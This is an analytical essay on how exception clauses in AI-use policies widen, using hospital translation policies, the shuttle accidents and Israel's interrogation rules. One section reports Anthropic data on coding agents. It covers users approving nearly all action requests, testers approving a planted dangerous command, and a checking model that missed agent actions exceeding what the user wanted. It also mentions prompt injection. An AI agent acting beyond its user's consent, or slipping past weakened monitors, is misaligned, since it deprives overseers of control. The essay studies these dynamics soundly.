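# How narrow exceptions in AI deployment policies widen into routine use, and how to write and monitor them so that they do not

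## What an exception clause is and the ways it can widen

An organisation's policy for using an AI system may forbid some uses outright, or require a qualified person to make or check certain decisions. Many policies also contain exception clauses, which permit what the main rule forbids under stated conditions, such as in an emergency, when no qualified person is free, or for particular customers. An exception widens when what it covers grows, in practice or on paper, beyond the purpose its authors gave for it. A rare departure can then become routine without anyone having decided that it should.

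Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans everyone who uses the company's Claude models from weapons design and many kinds of surveillance, among other things. Its introduction, however, lets the company agree different restrictions with some government bodies, fitted to each one's "public mission and legal authorities", if the agreed restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input. Outside a few listed categories, senior officials must approve these weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive that review "in cases of urgent military need". Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust, which runs hospitals in England, expects staff to use interpreters with patients who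 do not speak English. Under its *Trust Policy for Access and Delivery of Interpreting Services* (2025), Google Translate "should only be used with extreme caution when alternatives are not available".

### The six parts of a clause

An exception clause has six parts, whether or not they are all written down. The main rule is what applies when the exception does not. The trigger is the condition that must hold before anyone may use the exception, and the decider is whoever judges that it holds. The scope is what the exception permits, and the duration is how long the permission lasts. The record is what the user of the exception must write down.

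| Part | Anthropic | US Department of Defense | Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | The policy's use restrictions | Senior review of autonomous weapons | Staff use an interpreter |
| Trigger | A government customer, with adequate restrictions and safeguards | "Urgent military need" | Alternatives "not available" |
| Who decides | The company | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Blank |
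| Scope | Tailored to the customer's mission and legal powers | The review requirements | Blank, apart from "extreme caution" |
| Duration | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Record | A contract | Blank | Blank |

A blank means that the clause itself omits that part, though other rules may supply it. None of the three clauses has a duration. Where a part is missing, the person using the clause has to decide what it should be. A nurse with a frightened patient at three in the morning must decide whether a twenty-minute wait for a telephone interpreter counts as "not available", and whether a phone app is acceptable for explaining an operation or only for asking about pain.

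A more detailed clause leaves less open to interpretation. Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust's *Interpreting, Translation and Communication Policy and Procedure* (2025) covers relatives and friends, rather than machines, standing in for an interpreter. The trigger is an "emergency or acute situation", and the scope is "basic information". Staff must request an interpreter "at the earliest opportunity", which works as a limit on duration because the permission is supposed to end when the interpreter comes on the line. Even in an emergency, staff must use a professional interpreter in matters of child protection or vulnerable adults, including for basic information.

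Even this clause leaves room for wider use. The policy elsewhere defines an emergency as a case "where life, health or liberty is at risk", but it doesn't define "acute situation", which could cover much of a hospital's work. Staff must also sign, date and stamp a declaration in the notes when a patient chooses a relative over an interpreter, but the sentence on emergencies doesn't require a declaration. A reviewer at Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust would therefore find it easier to count how often patients refused an interpreter than how often staff used the emergency exception.

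### Exemption, waiver, override and fallback use

People call several different arrangements "exceptions". The interpreting policy of Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust contains four of them, so it is a useful example for telling them apart.

An exemption is a standing category of cases to which the rule does not apply, so no one has to decide each time. Since September 2025 the trust's staff have had to book interpreters by video or telephone, but they may book one in person if the case is on a list. The list includes breaking the news of a terminal diagnosis, MRI scans with contrast, and any patient with a learning disability.

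A waiver is a decision by a named authority to lift a requirement for one case, system or customer. For example, staff can ask the divisional director of nursing for permission for a patient who is not on the list, explaining why it is needed. If the director agrees, the details go to the deputy chief nurse.

In an emergency override, the person on the spot sets the rule aside because waiting for permission would do harm. The trust lets bilingual staff who are not trained interpreters help in an emergency, once colleagues have tried everything else. It also says this should happen "only in discussion with Senior Nursing staff", so the clause is part override and part waiver, as real clauses often are.

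Fallback use means letting an AI system act alone because the human who should decide is absent, busy or out of contact. The sentence on Google Translate covers this kind of use. It can happen when there is no danger, since a calm ward may still have no interpreter. A clinician is in the room, but one who does not speak the patient's language cannot tell whether the translation is right, so the software is acting alone when it translates.

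In practice, these exceptions differ in when someone else can stop a bad use. They can do so when the policy's writers draw up the list of exemptions, or before each use if it requires a waiver. A second person normally sees an override or a fallback use only afterwards, if at all, so these two depend most on the record.

The same kinds of exception appear in company and military texts. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations in areas such as insurance and public benefits, but exempts certain decisions wholly favourable to the individual, such as paying a claim, though a partial payment does not qualify. The company's contracts with governments are closer to waivers, and so are the programmes that let security and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards. The weapons directive has both a list of exempt systems and a waiver.

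### Four routes of widening

Sometimes an exception clause is used more often even though its wording and interpretation haven't changed. For example, if a hospital cuts its night-time interpreter cover, a clause meant for the occasional failed call to an interpreter will apply every night. Each use is within the rules, but the hospital's own decision has made the clause's trigger occur more often.

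A looser reading is harder to see. "Not available" comes to mean "not available in the next five minutes", and later "not worth the wait". Some triggers are easier to stretch than others. Calderdale and Huddersfield NHS Foundation Trust's *Using Google Translate for written information* introduces a procedure for "people who need information quickly". Staff must attach a disclaimer and may not use the process for leaflets that go into the trust's permanent collection, but most patients want information quickly, so that condition excludes few of them. The trust also explains that translating every leaflet into every language would be costly, which is true whether or not a request is urgent. Staff who think the procedure is meant to save money will read "quickly" more loosely than staff who think it is meant for urgent requests, though there is no sign that anyone at the trust has done so.

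Redrafting changes the text itself, as when a committee adds discharge letters to a list of permitted uses. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust added its sentence on Google Translate this way, after its clinical governance group approved the policy in September 2022 on condition that the advice was included. It is unclear whether this widened use, because the sentence would have been a restriction if staff had been using the app freely and a permission if they had been avoiding it. The policy's table of amendments doesn't show which was the case, since it records changes to the text and not what staff did on the wards.

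The remaining route is renewal, where a temporary permission is extended repeatedly until it is effectively permanent. The same table of amendments illustrates this. Managers at the trust extended the interpreting policy twelve times between August 2015 and January 2021, usually for three to twelve months, before they completed a full review in January 2022. One extension was to wait for the appointment of a lead nurse, and another covered the COVID-19 period. These extensions applied to a whole policy rather than an exception, and the advice on Google Translate came later. But managers would face the same choice each time an exception was due to expire. They could extend it by adding one line or carry out a review, which took this trust years to complete.

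Each of these four routes leaves different evidence. Anyone with two versions of a policy can find a redraft by comparing them, and renewals show up in the dates. Growth in use shows up in a log, if someone keeps one. A looser reading shows up only in the reasons people give for individual uses, so it is the easiest of the four to miss.

### The exception rate

The basic measure of use is the exception rate:

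exception rate = uses of the exception ÷ all cases to which the main rule applied in the same period

Suppose that 1,000 appointments in a quarter need an interpreter, and staff use a translation app under the clause in 20 of them. The rate is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. The denominator includes only appointments that needed an interpreter. If the hospital held 20,000 appointments in total, dividing by that figure would give 0.1% and make almost any amount of use look negligible.

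The count alone can mislead in either direction. If next year there are 60 uses in 6,000 eligible cases, the count has tripled but the rate has halved to 1%. If there are again 20 uses but only 400 eligible cases, the count is unchanged but the rate has risen to 5%. This matters for AI because total use may grow quickly. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026) reports that in California, long-established interpreting companies are adding AI to their services, start-ups are competing with them, and newer vendors claim cost savings of 50% to 70%. Health organisations there have so far mostly limited their trials to low-risk material such as reminders and pre-visit instructions. As an organisation uses AI for more of its work, more cases come under its rules on human review, so the number of exceptions would rise even if everyone behaved as before.

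The rate has its own weakness, because redrafting the rule can lower it. In the example of 1,000 cases and 20 uses, suppose 12 of the uses fell among 200 cases that involved explaining discharge instructions. If the hospital then exempts discharge instructions from the rule, 8 uses remain in 800 cases and the rate drops from 2% to 1%, even though staff may now use the app in all 200 exempted cases. Anyone comparing rates before and after a change in the text has to hold the set of eligible cases fixed, or at least report the exempted cases beside the rate.

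A rising rate does not establish widening either, because there may simply have been more real emergencies. It helps to split the rate up. Let t be the share of eligible cases in which the trigger really held, u the share of those in which staff used the exception, and v the share of the other cases in which they used it anyway. Then:

exception rate = t × u + (1 − t) × v

In the original example, suppose the trigger held in 20 cases and staff used the app in exactly those, so that t is 2%, u is 100% and v is zero. The next quarter, a flood cuts off the telephone lines for a week, the trigger holds in 50 cases, and staff use the app in all 50. The rate rises to 5%, although staff still used the app only when the trigger held. The rate would also be 5% if the trigger had held in only 20 cases and staff had used the app in those and in 30 others where an interpreter was free. In that case only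 v would have risen, as it does when staff read the clause more loosely.

To separate the two, someone has to check a sample of uses against a source other than the user's own account. Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust's booking platform records the date, time, department and language of each interpreter booking, along with cancellations. A reviewer could use such records to see whether anyone had tried to get an interpreter first. Even when the trigger is confirmed, a rise in t can itself be widening if the organisation caused the shortage. Unlike a flood, a shortage of interpreters can result from the hospital's own decision about how many to pay for.

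Small counts vary by chance. If the underlying rate is steady at 2%, a quarter with 1,000 eligible cases will usually produce between 12 and 28 uses of the exception, so a rise from 20 to 25 is weak evidence that the rate has changed.

### What counts as evidence of widening

Good evidence of widening compares at least two dates and refers back to the exception's stated purpose. A rise in the exception's rate of use would count if the share of uses with a confirmed trigger fell over the same period. So would uses outside the stated scope, such as using an app approved for basic information in consent discussions, or a new version of the text with a weaker trigger. Repeated renewals count if nobody checked each time whether the original need remained. None of this shows that the widening was a mistake, because the tool may have improved or the first version of the exception may have been too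 strict.

Neither a count of uses nor the existence of an exception clause is enough to show that an exception has widened. Growth in a use that was never an exception does not count. Hillingdon Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Additional translation tool supports better patient care* presents live machine translation as an ordinary option, with interpreters still available to patients who want one in person. It sets no trigger for using the tool, so heavier use would be adoption rather than widening. Breaking a rule that has no exception is not widening either. The NSW Multicultural Health Communication Service (2020), an Australian public health body, quotes a rule that staff "should not use apps or other online machine translation services" for clinical or official information. A nurse who opens an app for that purpose is breaking the rule, however common the habit becomes.

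*Translation Services and Technologies in the NHS* (2025), from the Centre for Translation Studies at the University of Surrey, reports on freedom-of-information requests sent in 2023 to all 210 NHS trusts in England, of which 187 replied. The researchers found machine translation on the websites of 141 trusts (75%), but only 28 (15%) said they followed a formal policy on it and 9 (5%) had carried out a risk assessment. This is strong evidence of use without rules, but it doesn't show that an exception widened, because the survey covers a single date and most of these trusts had no formal policy from which to make an exception. The survey also gives a reason to distrust low self-reported figures, since only 47 trusts said they used machine translation when asked directly, a third of the number whose websites had it.

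## Why exceptions become routine in organisations

Researchers who study accidents have proposed several explanations for why people let an exception widen by the four routes even when they know what it was for. The best known concerns NASA's space shuttle, which flew repeatedly with a fault that its designers had never meant to allow.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On 28 January 1986, a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed, and all seven people on board died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions behind the launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and described what she called the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable because no disaster has followed. She found the same sequence repeatedly in NASA's records: engineers noticed a sign of danger, officials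 formally acknowledged the higher risk, engineers analysed it, officials accepted it in writing, and the shuttle flew.

According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, nobody at first expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one ring by 0.053 inches, but nobody reported this to the headquarters review before the next flight. The tenth flight, in February 1984, returned with erosion in both boosters. Thiokol had calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had still sealed in a laboratory test. Marshall's problem report concluded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". Damage that nobody had expected now had a permitted maximum of 0.090 inches, only about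 5% below the worst damage in that test.

By then NASA had also waived one of its own requirements. Most shuttle systems had to survive a single failure, and the booster joints relied on a second O-ring to do so. In 1982, tests convinced Marshall's managers that this ring might not seal once pressure had built up inside the motor. The joint therefore no longer met the requirement, and on 28 March 1983 L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed a waiver. Two managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let the next launch, a week later, go ahead. Weeks denied this. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme one level down, testified that he had expected both seals to work except when the dimensions of the parts happened to combine badly. The waiver was not limited to those cases, so it was broader than the exception he had in mind.

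Two years later, NASA was again citing the second ring, a backup it had officially stopped relying on, as a reason to fly. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, engineers found that gas had got past the first ring in joints on both boosters. Thiokol told Marshall that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Officials at the headquarters review were told that the damage was acceptable partly because of "redundancy", meaning the second ring.

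In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The first O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum, and had never sealed. The second was damaged too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded in July by imposing a launch constraint, which formally blocked flights while a problem was open. Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint held until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy described a weaker test to the commission, in which his team had to present the latest data before each launch and show that the damage was within its experience. He waived the constraint for all seven flights that followed, ending with the one on which Challenger was lost. Engineers found erosion or signs of heat on O-rings after five of the first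 six.

This is a looser reading of a trigger, and it became looser with use because managers compared each flight with past experience, which came to include every damaged flight. When a commission member suggested to Mulloy that his criteria for flying had risen along with the damage, he agreed.

The constraint arose from damage at the nozzle, but Marshall recorded no constraint in its report on the joints between segments, the kind that failed on Challenger. Senior managers apparently didn't know about the constraint, although NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the level above. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem while he and his colleagues were still looking for a solution. When the commission's chairman asked why, Russell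 replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, so the final review did not treat it as an open constraint. Mulloy called the entry an error. One commissioner suspected that somebody had grown tired of reviewing the problem before every flight.

People disagree about what kind of failure this was. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known about the hazard, but did not inform senior officials or act promptly. Vaughan put more weight on how closely they had followed the rules. In her account, NASA approved each departure through its procedures, and the people involved believed they were doing careful engineering. If she is right, telling staff to obey the rules would not have helped much, because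 the rules allowed waivers and the managers used them.

### Safe outcomes as evidence

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes in much the same way as eroded O-rings. In both cases, the first decision to keep flying set a precedent. Engineers took later damage as a sign that the design was behaving as predicted, and the lack of a disaster as proof of a safety margin. The board compared this growing body of accepted experience to an "elastic waistband".

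After Challenger, NASA introduced the label "in-family" for problems within past experience, so that engineers could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. Foam strikes were given this label and so received less attention. The burden of proof also shifted to the engineers. When they asked for photographs of Columbia's wing in orbit, managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it.

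A safe flight is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. The space shuttle flew safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster. If every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance (0.96²⁴) of 24 safe flights in a row. With 95% confidence, a run of that length rules out only risks above about 12% per flight. Even this assumes that all the flights were alike, but Challenger took off with its booster joints at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. A ward that has used a translation app 24 times without apparent harm has similarly weak evidence of safety. Its evidence may be even weaker, because a patient who misunderstood the app may never tell anyone.

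Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette, but the Columbia board thought this comparison was only possible in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent. NASA's managers looked at one incident at a time, often with several uneventful flights in between, and each decision seemed correct when they made it. This suggests that even a careful person granting an exception will find it hard to notice a trend unless someone shows them all the earlier cases together.

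NASA also had trouble keeping track of its exceptions. By the time of the Columbia accident, its list of critical items contained 5,396 hazards, and NASA rated 4,222 of them as capable of destroying the shuttle and killing the crew. The board found waivers for 3,233 of these 4,222 hazards (77%). More than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

The 77% describes a single date, and NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical component, so the figure is not evidence of widening. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* reports a comparison over time by the newspaper *Florida Today*, which found 1,672 waivers for critical flaws in force at Columbia's last launch, twice as many as at Challenger's. The newspaper evidently counted differently from the board, but if it used the same method for both dates, the number of waivers did grow. NASA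 later cut the total, and Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, said that this had removed clutter and out-of-date paperwork, so some of the waivers were probably obsolete. Obsolete waivers also do harm, because a manager faced with 3,000 waivers will struggle to find the ones that matter.

The missing reviews are more worrying than the total, because a waiver that nobody reopens for ten years is permanent in practice, even if every signature on it is valid. The board wanted an independent engineering authority to take charge of waivers. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Mulloy had been responsible both for having the boosters ready to launch and for waiving the constraint on them.

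### Pressure and drift

Vaughan's explanation depends on what people come to believe, but the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a drift towards accidents that can happen even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured work as moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails financially; beyond the second, the workload is more than staff will accept; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers look for savings, which moves work away from the first boundary, and staff look for easier ways of doing things, which moves it away from the second. Both push work towards the third. Safety campaigns push the other way, but they would have to be continuous because the other pressures never stop.

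The third boundary is also hard to see. When there are several safeguards, skipping one usually has no visible effect because the others still work. Rasmussen pointed out that whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on which shortcuts other people are taking, and people may not know about each other's shortcuts.

Columbia's last months fit this description well. Managers were trying to launch a part of the space station by a date in February 2004, and by December 2002 the schedule had no spare time left. In October 2002 a large piece of foam had hit one of the boosters. The Columbia board found that managers first set the deadline for dealing with the problem after the next launch, then postponed it until after the following flight, which was Columbia's last. They had no new evidence that foam was safe. While Columbia was still in orbit, one manager, Linda Ham, called the reasoning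 behind the decision to keep flying "lousy".

On 14 April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, studied the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000). When entering the no-fly zone, the helicopter crews routinely kept the radio frequency and identification code they used outside it, although other aircraft changed both. The fighter pilots checked for the code that friendly aircraft were expected to use inside the zone, and the helicopters did not return it. Local practice gradually moves away from written procedure as each group adapts to its own work, a process Snook called practical drift. This can continue for years if the groups seldom depend on each other. It becomes dangerous when they suddenly do, because each assumes that the others are following the written rules.

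The three accounts overlap but make different predictions. Suppose nurses on one ward start using a translation app well beyond the emergencies for which the hospital allowed it. Vaughan's account predicts that their idea of acceptable use will loosen after each uneventful case, so they should keep using the app even when the hospital hires more interpreters, because they now think it is safe. Rasmussen's account predicts that use will rise and fall with the time and money that interpreters require, even among nurses who still consider the app risky. If use drops after the hospital hires more interpreters, pressure to save time and money is the better explanation.

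Snook's account predicts that wards will differ from one another and that managers reading the policy won't know. It also predicts that harm is most likely at a handover. A surgeon who reads in the notes that a patient has understood the operation may assume that an interpreter was present, when a nurse used the app instead. Explanations based on belief in the app's safety or on pressure of work would not predict that handovers are especially risky.

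Both shuttle accidents show the patterns that Vaughan and Rasmussen described. The accidents are weaker examples of practical drift, because NASA documented many of its departures from the standard and reviewed them at formal meetings. Documenting exceptions therefore doesn't prevent them from widening, although it makes the widening easier to reconstruct.

### Automatic approval in coding agents

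The best current evidence from AI comes from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Its original default was to ask the user before each such action, but users could let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this choice varied with experience, using interactive sessions by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

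The rise is large and gradual, as Vaughan's account would predict. But the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and people who use a coding agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the beginning. To rule this out, the researchers would have to follow the same users from their first session. Anthropic also notes that new users start with manual approval because it is the default, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting they prefer.

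Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is the time between the agent starting work and stopping), while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic concludes that people shift from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, a rise in automatic approval is not simply a loss of oversight.

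That interpretation is plausible, but the interruption rate only partly supports it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* took the same figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and 91% of their turns pass without an interruption. The reasons for interrupting also matter. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some people interrupted because they already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And users have to notice a problem in time to interrupt, whereas a request for approval stops the agent until they answer.

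Later figures suggest that the approval requests were themselves a weak form of oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them, and the earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a figure of 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness, but users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands.

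Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each harmless request seems to have made testers less wary of the next, as a safe flight does, though tiredness alone would produce the same decline. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also using the result to promote a replacement for manual approval.

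Some users had gone further and written standing permissions. By June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that let the agent run any command, and another 43% had a rule that was nearly as broad. A rule allowing all Python commands, for example, names only one program but lets the agent do almost anything on the computer. The share of users with standing permissions for commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, told Anthropic that fatigue with the requests had been pushing its engineers towards this setting, the kind of pressure Rasmussen described.

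In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Acting without a person's approval used to be an exception and is now the default, with a different safeguard. This may well be justified, because the checking model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

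The checking model can also treat a past approval as a precedent. In an earlier test, the checking model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent, such as the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session.

These data describe the habits of individual programmers more than the policies of organisations. Automatic approval in Claude Code is not limited to particular circumstances, such as emergencies, so increased use of it is closer to adoption than to the widening of an exception. The standing permissions are a better parallel, because many of them permit far more than they appear to.

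Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay of December 2025. He argued that companies come to trust the output of AI models because nothing has gone badly wrong yet, and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. His main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Simon Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommended the essay because he had been wondering whether anyone would care about such attacks before one caused serious economic harm. Rehberger argues by analogy and doesn't measure how often companies relax their safeguards. The analogy may understate the problem, because an attacker can wait until a system has more access, and the absence of earlier attacks is weak evidence that the system will be safe then.

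### Do exceptions usually widen?

The claim that any exception will eventually widen until it replaces the rule is a slippery-slope argument, and such arguments are often bad. Frederick Schauer's "Slippery Slopes" (1985) points out that someone who makes one usually concedes that the present case is acceptable and objects to a different, future case. They therefore have to explain why people won't be able to stop in between. A vague boundary is not enough of an explanation, because people often draw clear lines where the underlying distinction is vague. They also have to explain why the change would go in one direction and not the other. Otherwise, someone who argues that letting nurses use an app to ask about pain will lead to using it for consent to surgery could equally argue that banning it for consent will lead to banning it for directions to the car park.

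In "The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope" (2003), Eugene Volokh, also a legal scholar, says a slope exists when one decision makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a second decision that those who made the first would oppose. He described several ways this can happen. The first decision may make the second cheaper, as when a hospital buys tablets and software licences for emergencies and can then use them every day at little extra cost. It may change attitudes, because people infer that something is all right if it is allowed. Each step may also seem too small to be worth opposing. And once one group has an exception, it can be hard to explain why a similar group should not have it too.

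Volokh was writing mainly about legislation and court decisions, but his mechanisms can be turned into questions about a particular clause. Will using the exception make further use easier? Will people take the permission as a sign that the practice is safe? Can the scope grow in steps that nobody has to approve? If the answer to all three is no, there is little reason to fear a slippery slope. For the O-rings, the answer to the second and third questions was plainly yes.

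Accident studies can't show how often exceptions widen, because they start from cases that ended badly. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each have one exception, that 100 of these exceptions widen, and that 10% of the widened exceptions lead to an accident, compared with 1% of the others. There will be 19 accidents, 10 of them involving a widened exception. Investigators will therefore find widening in more than half of their cases, although only 10% of the exceptions widened.

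NASA did not normalise every fault. The Columbia board noted that the agency stopped launches over wiring faults and cracked parts, sometimes for months, because those problems had an obvious link to losing a shuttle. NASA normalised other faults under similar pressure, so neither pressure nor habit seems to be enough by itself. This suggests that how serious a problem looks at first makes a large difference.

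The choice of cases can change the conclusion, as the Challenger inquiry showed. The night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of only those earlier flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. O-rings in the joints between booster segments had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder. Leaving out the undamaged flights hid the danger of cold, but a study of policy exceptions that leaves out the uneventful ones is more likely to exaggerate the danger.

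A fair sample must start from exceptions instead of accidents. Researchers could list every exception clause that a defined group of organisations adopted in one year, before knowing what became of any of them. They would record each clause's purpose, trigger and scope, then check at fixed intervals how often people used it, how often its trigger had actually been met, and whether the wording had changed. Clauses that expired, went unused or were tightened would have to stay in the sample. The people judging whether a clause had widened should not know whether any harm followed, since knowing about an accident makes earlier decisions look worse. Existing records such as hospital override logs could supply some of this data, but only for organisations that keep them, which may be the more careful ones.

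Even a sample of 100 clauses would be useful. If 20 of them widened, the true share would probably lie between about 13% and 29%, which would be enough to show that widening is neither rare nor inevitable. Testing whether Vaughan's, Rasmussen's or Snook's explanation fits best would take more clauses, as well as information on workload, costs and what staff believed. Anthropic's study of coding sessions meets one of these conditions by including the sessions in which nothing went wrong. But it does not record what each user first meant automatic approval to cover, so it can't show how many went beyond that.

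## Deciding whether to allow an exception at all

Whoever writes an AI policy should first decide whether to allow an exception at all, since leaving it out removes the risk that it will widen. The policy can ban a use outright, ban it with a written exception, or adopt a different main rule that fits the work better. For example, a hospital worried about translation apps could ban them entirely, ban them except when staff cannot reach an interpreter, or allow them for simple questions and ban them for everything else.

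An outright ban is easy to understand and check, because any use is a breach. But if the ban is a mistake, someone in a real emergency must either break the rule or let harm happen. A written exception lets that person act openly and lets the organisation count its uses, though it can lead to harm if people use it in ways nobody meant to permit. Changing the main rule makes sense when the supposed exception comes up every day, but a use that should have stayed rare could become ordinary at once, because staff no longer have to give a reason for it.

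The choice between a ban and an exception depends partly on how often people would use the exception wrongly. As in the formula for the exception rate, t is how often the trigger really holds, and u and v are how often staff use the exception when it does and when it does not. Let B be the benefit of one justified use and H the harm of one unjustified use. Compared with a ban that everyone obeys, the exception does more good than harm if:

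t × u × B > (1 − t) × v × H

When emergencies are rare, even a slightly loose reading of an exception produces more unjustified uses than justified ones. Suppose that 10 cases in 1,000 are real emergencies. Staff use the app in all 10, and also in 1% of the other 990, which adds about 10 unjustified uses. The exception is then worth having if an unjustified use does less harm than a justified one does good. If that 1% rises to 5%, there are about 50 unjustified uses, and each must do less than a fifth as much harm as a justified use does good.

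People do not obey every ban, though. If half the staff would use the app in a real emergency even if it were banned, the exception adds only five justified uses, and its main benefit may be that the hospital finds out about all ten uses.

### Breaking a strict rule in secret

The best argument for written exceptions is that people may break a ban when they think lives depend on it. The organisation then has no record of the use and cannot tell whether it was a real emergency or just convenient. Even without a ban, managers may know little about how their staff use AI, as the survey of English hospital trusts suggested.

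A much graver example comes from Israel's General Security Service (now the Israel Security Agency), which interrogates terrorism suspects. Israeli law makes it a crime for a public servant to use force to obtain a confession or information. Kotef and Amir report in *Torture's Bureaucracy and the "Legitimacy Effect"* that interrogators used force anyway and lied about it under oath when suspects complained in court. After a series of scandals, a commission led by retired Supreme Court justice Moshe Landau investigated in 1987.

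The *Report of the Landau Enquiry Commission of 1987* (1987) concluded that interrogators should rely mainly on psychological pressure and deception, but that if these failed, "a moderate degree of physical coercion cannot be avoided". A secret part of the report set out the rules for interrogators. The commission could have recommended enforcing the ban, but it did not want to leave the fight against terrorism in a legal grey area, and it thought honest rules would be better than a ban that officials pretended to follow.

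### How the Landau rules worked in practice

The usual argument for such an allowance is the "ticking bomb" case, in which a suspect knows where a bomb is about to explode, there is no other way to find it, and many people will die if he stays silent. The commission relied on the legal defence of necessity, which excuses an otherwise criminal act that was immediately necessary to prevent severe harm. But the conditions it set were already broader than the bomb example, because they covered attacks that were not yet imminent but might happen at any moment.

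Israel's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed interrogations between 1988 and 1992. The findings stayed secret until the State Comptroller published the *Summary of the Report of the Review regarding Interrogations* (2000). Interrogators at the Gaza facility had broken the rules deliberately and on a wide scale, and there were some breaches elsewhere. The service's own written procedures had also widened the exception by permitting methods that were not on the commission's list and dropping some of its conditions. Some interrogators still lied to the courts, and others lied to their superiors. The written exception had therefore failed to end the concealment that was one of the main reasons for writing it.

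The review covered an unusually difficult period. After a Palestinian uprising began in December 1987, the number of people under interrogation rose to unprecedented levels without a matching increase in interrogators. The Comptroller thought the demand for quick results had made it very tempting to break the rules. She also found that supervision had improved and that the service had punished some breaches. She wrote that if the rules made the job impossible, the service should have asked ministers or parliament to change them, but it never did.

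Estimates of how widely the service used these methods come mostly from its critics. Ginbar (1998), in *Routine Torture*, a report for the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, estimated that the service interrogated 1,000 to 1,500 Palestinians a year and tortured about 85% of them. HaMoked, another Israeli human rights group, had clear information on 109 people interrogated in 1996 and 1997, and 93 of them, also about 85%, had endured at least painful binding, sensory isolation and sleep deprivation. People who seek help from a human rights group may have had worse treatment than average, so the true share could have been lower.

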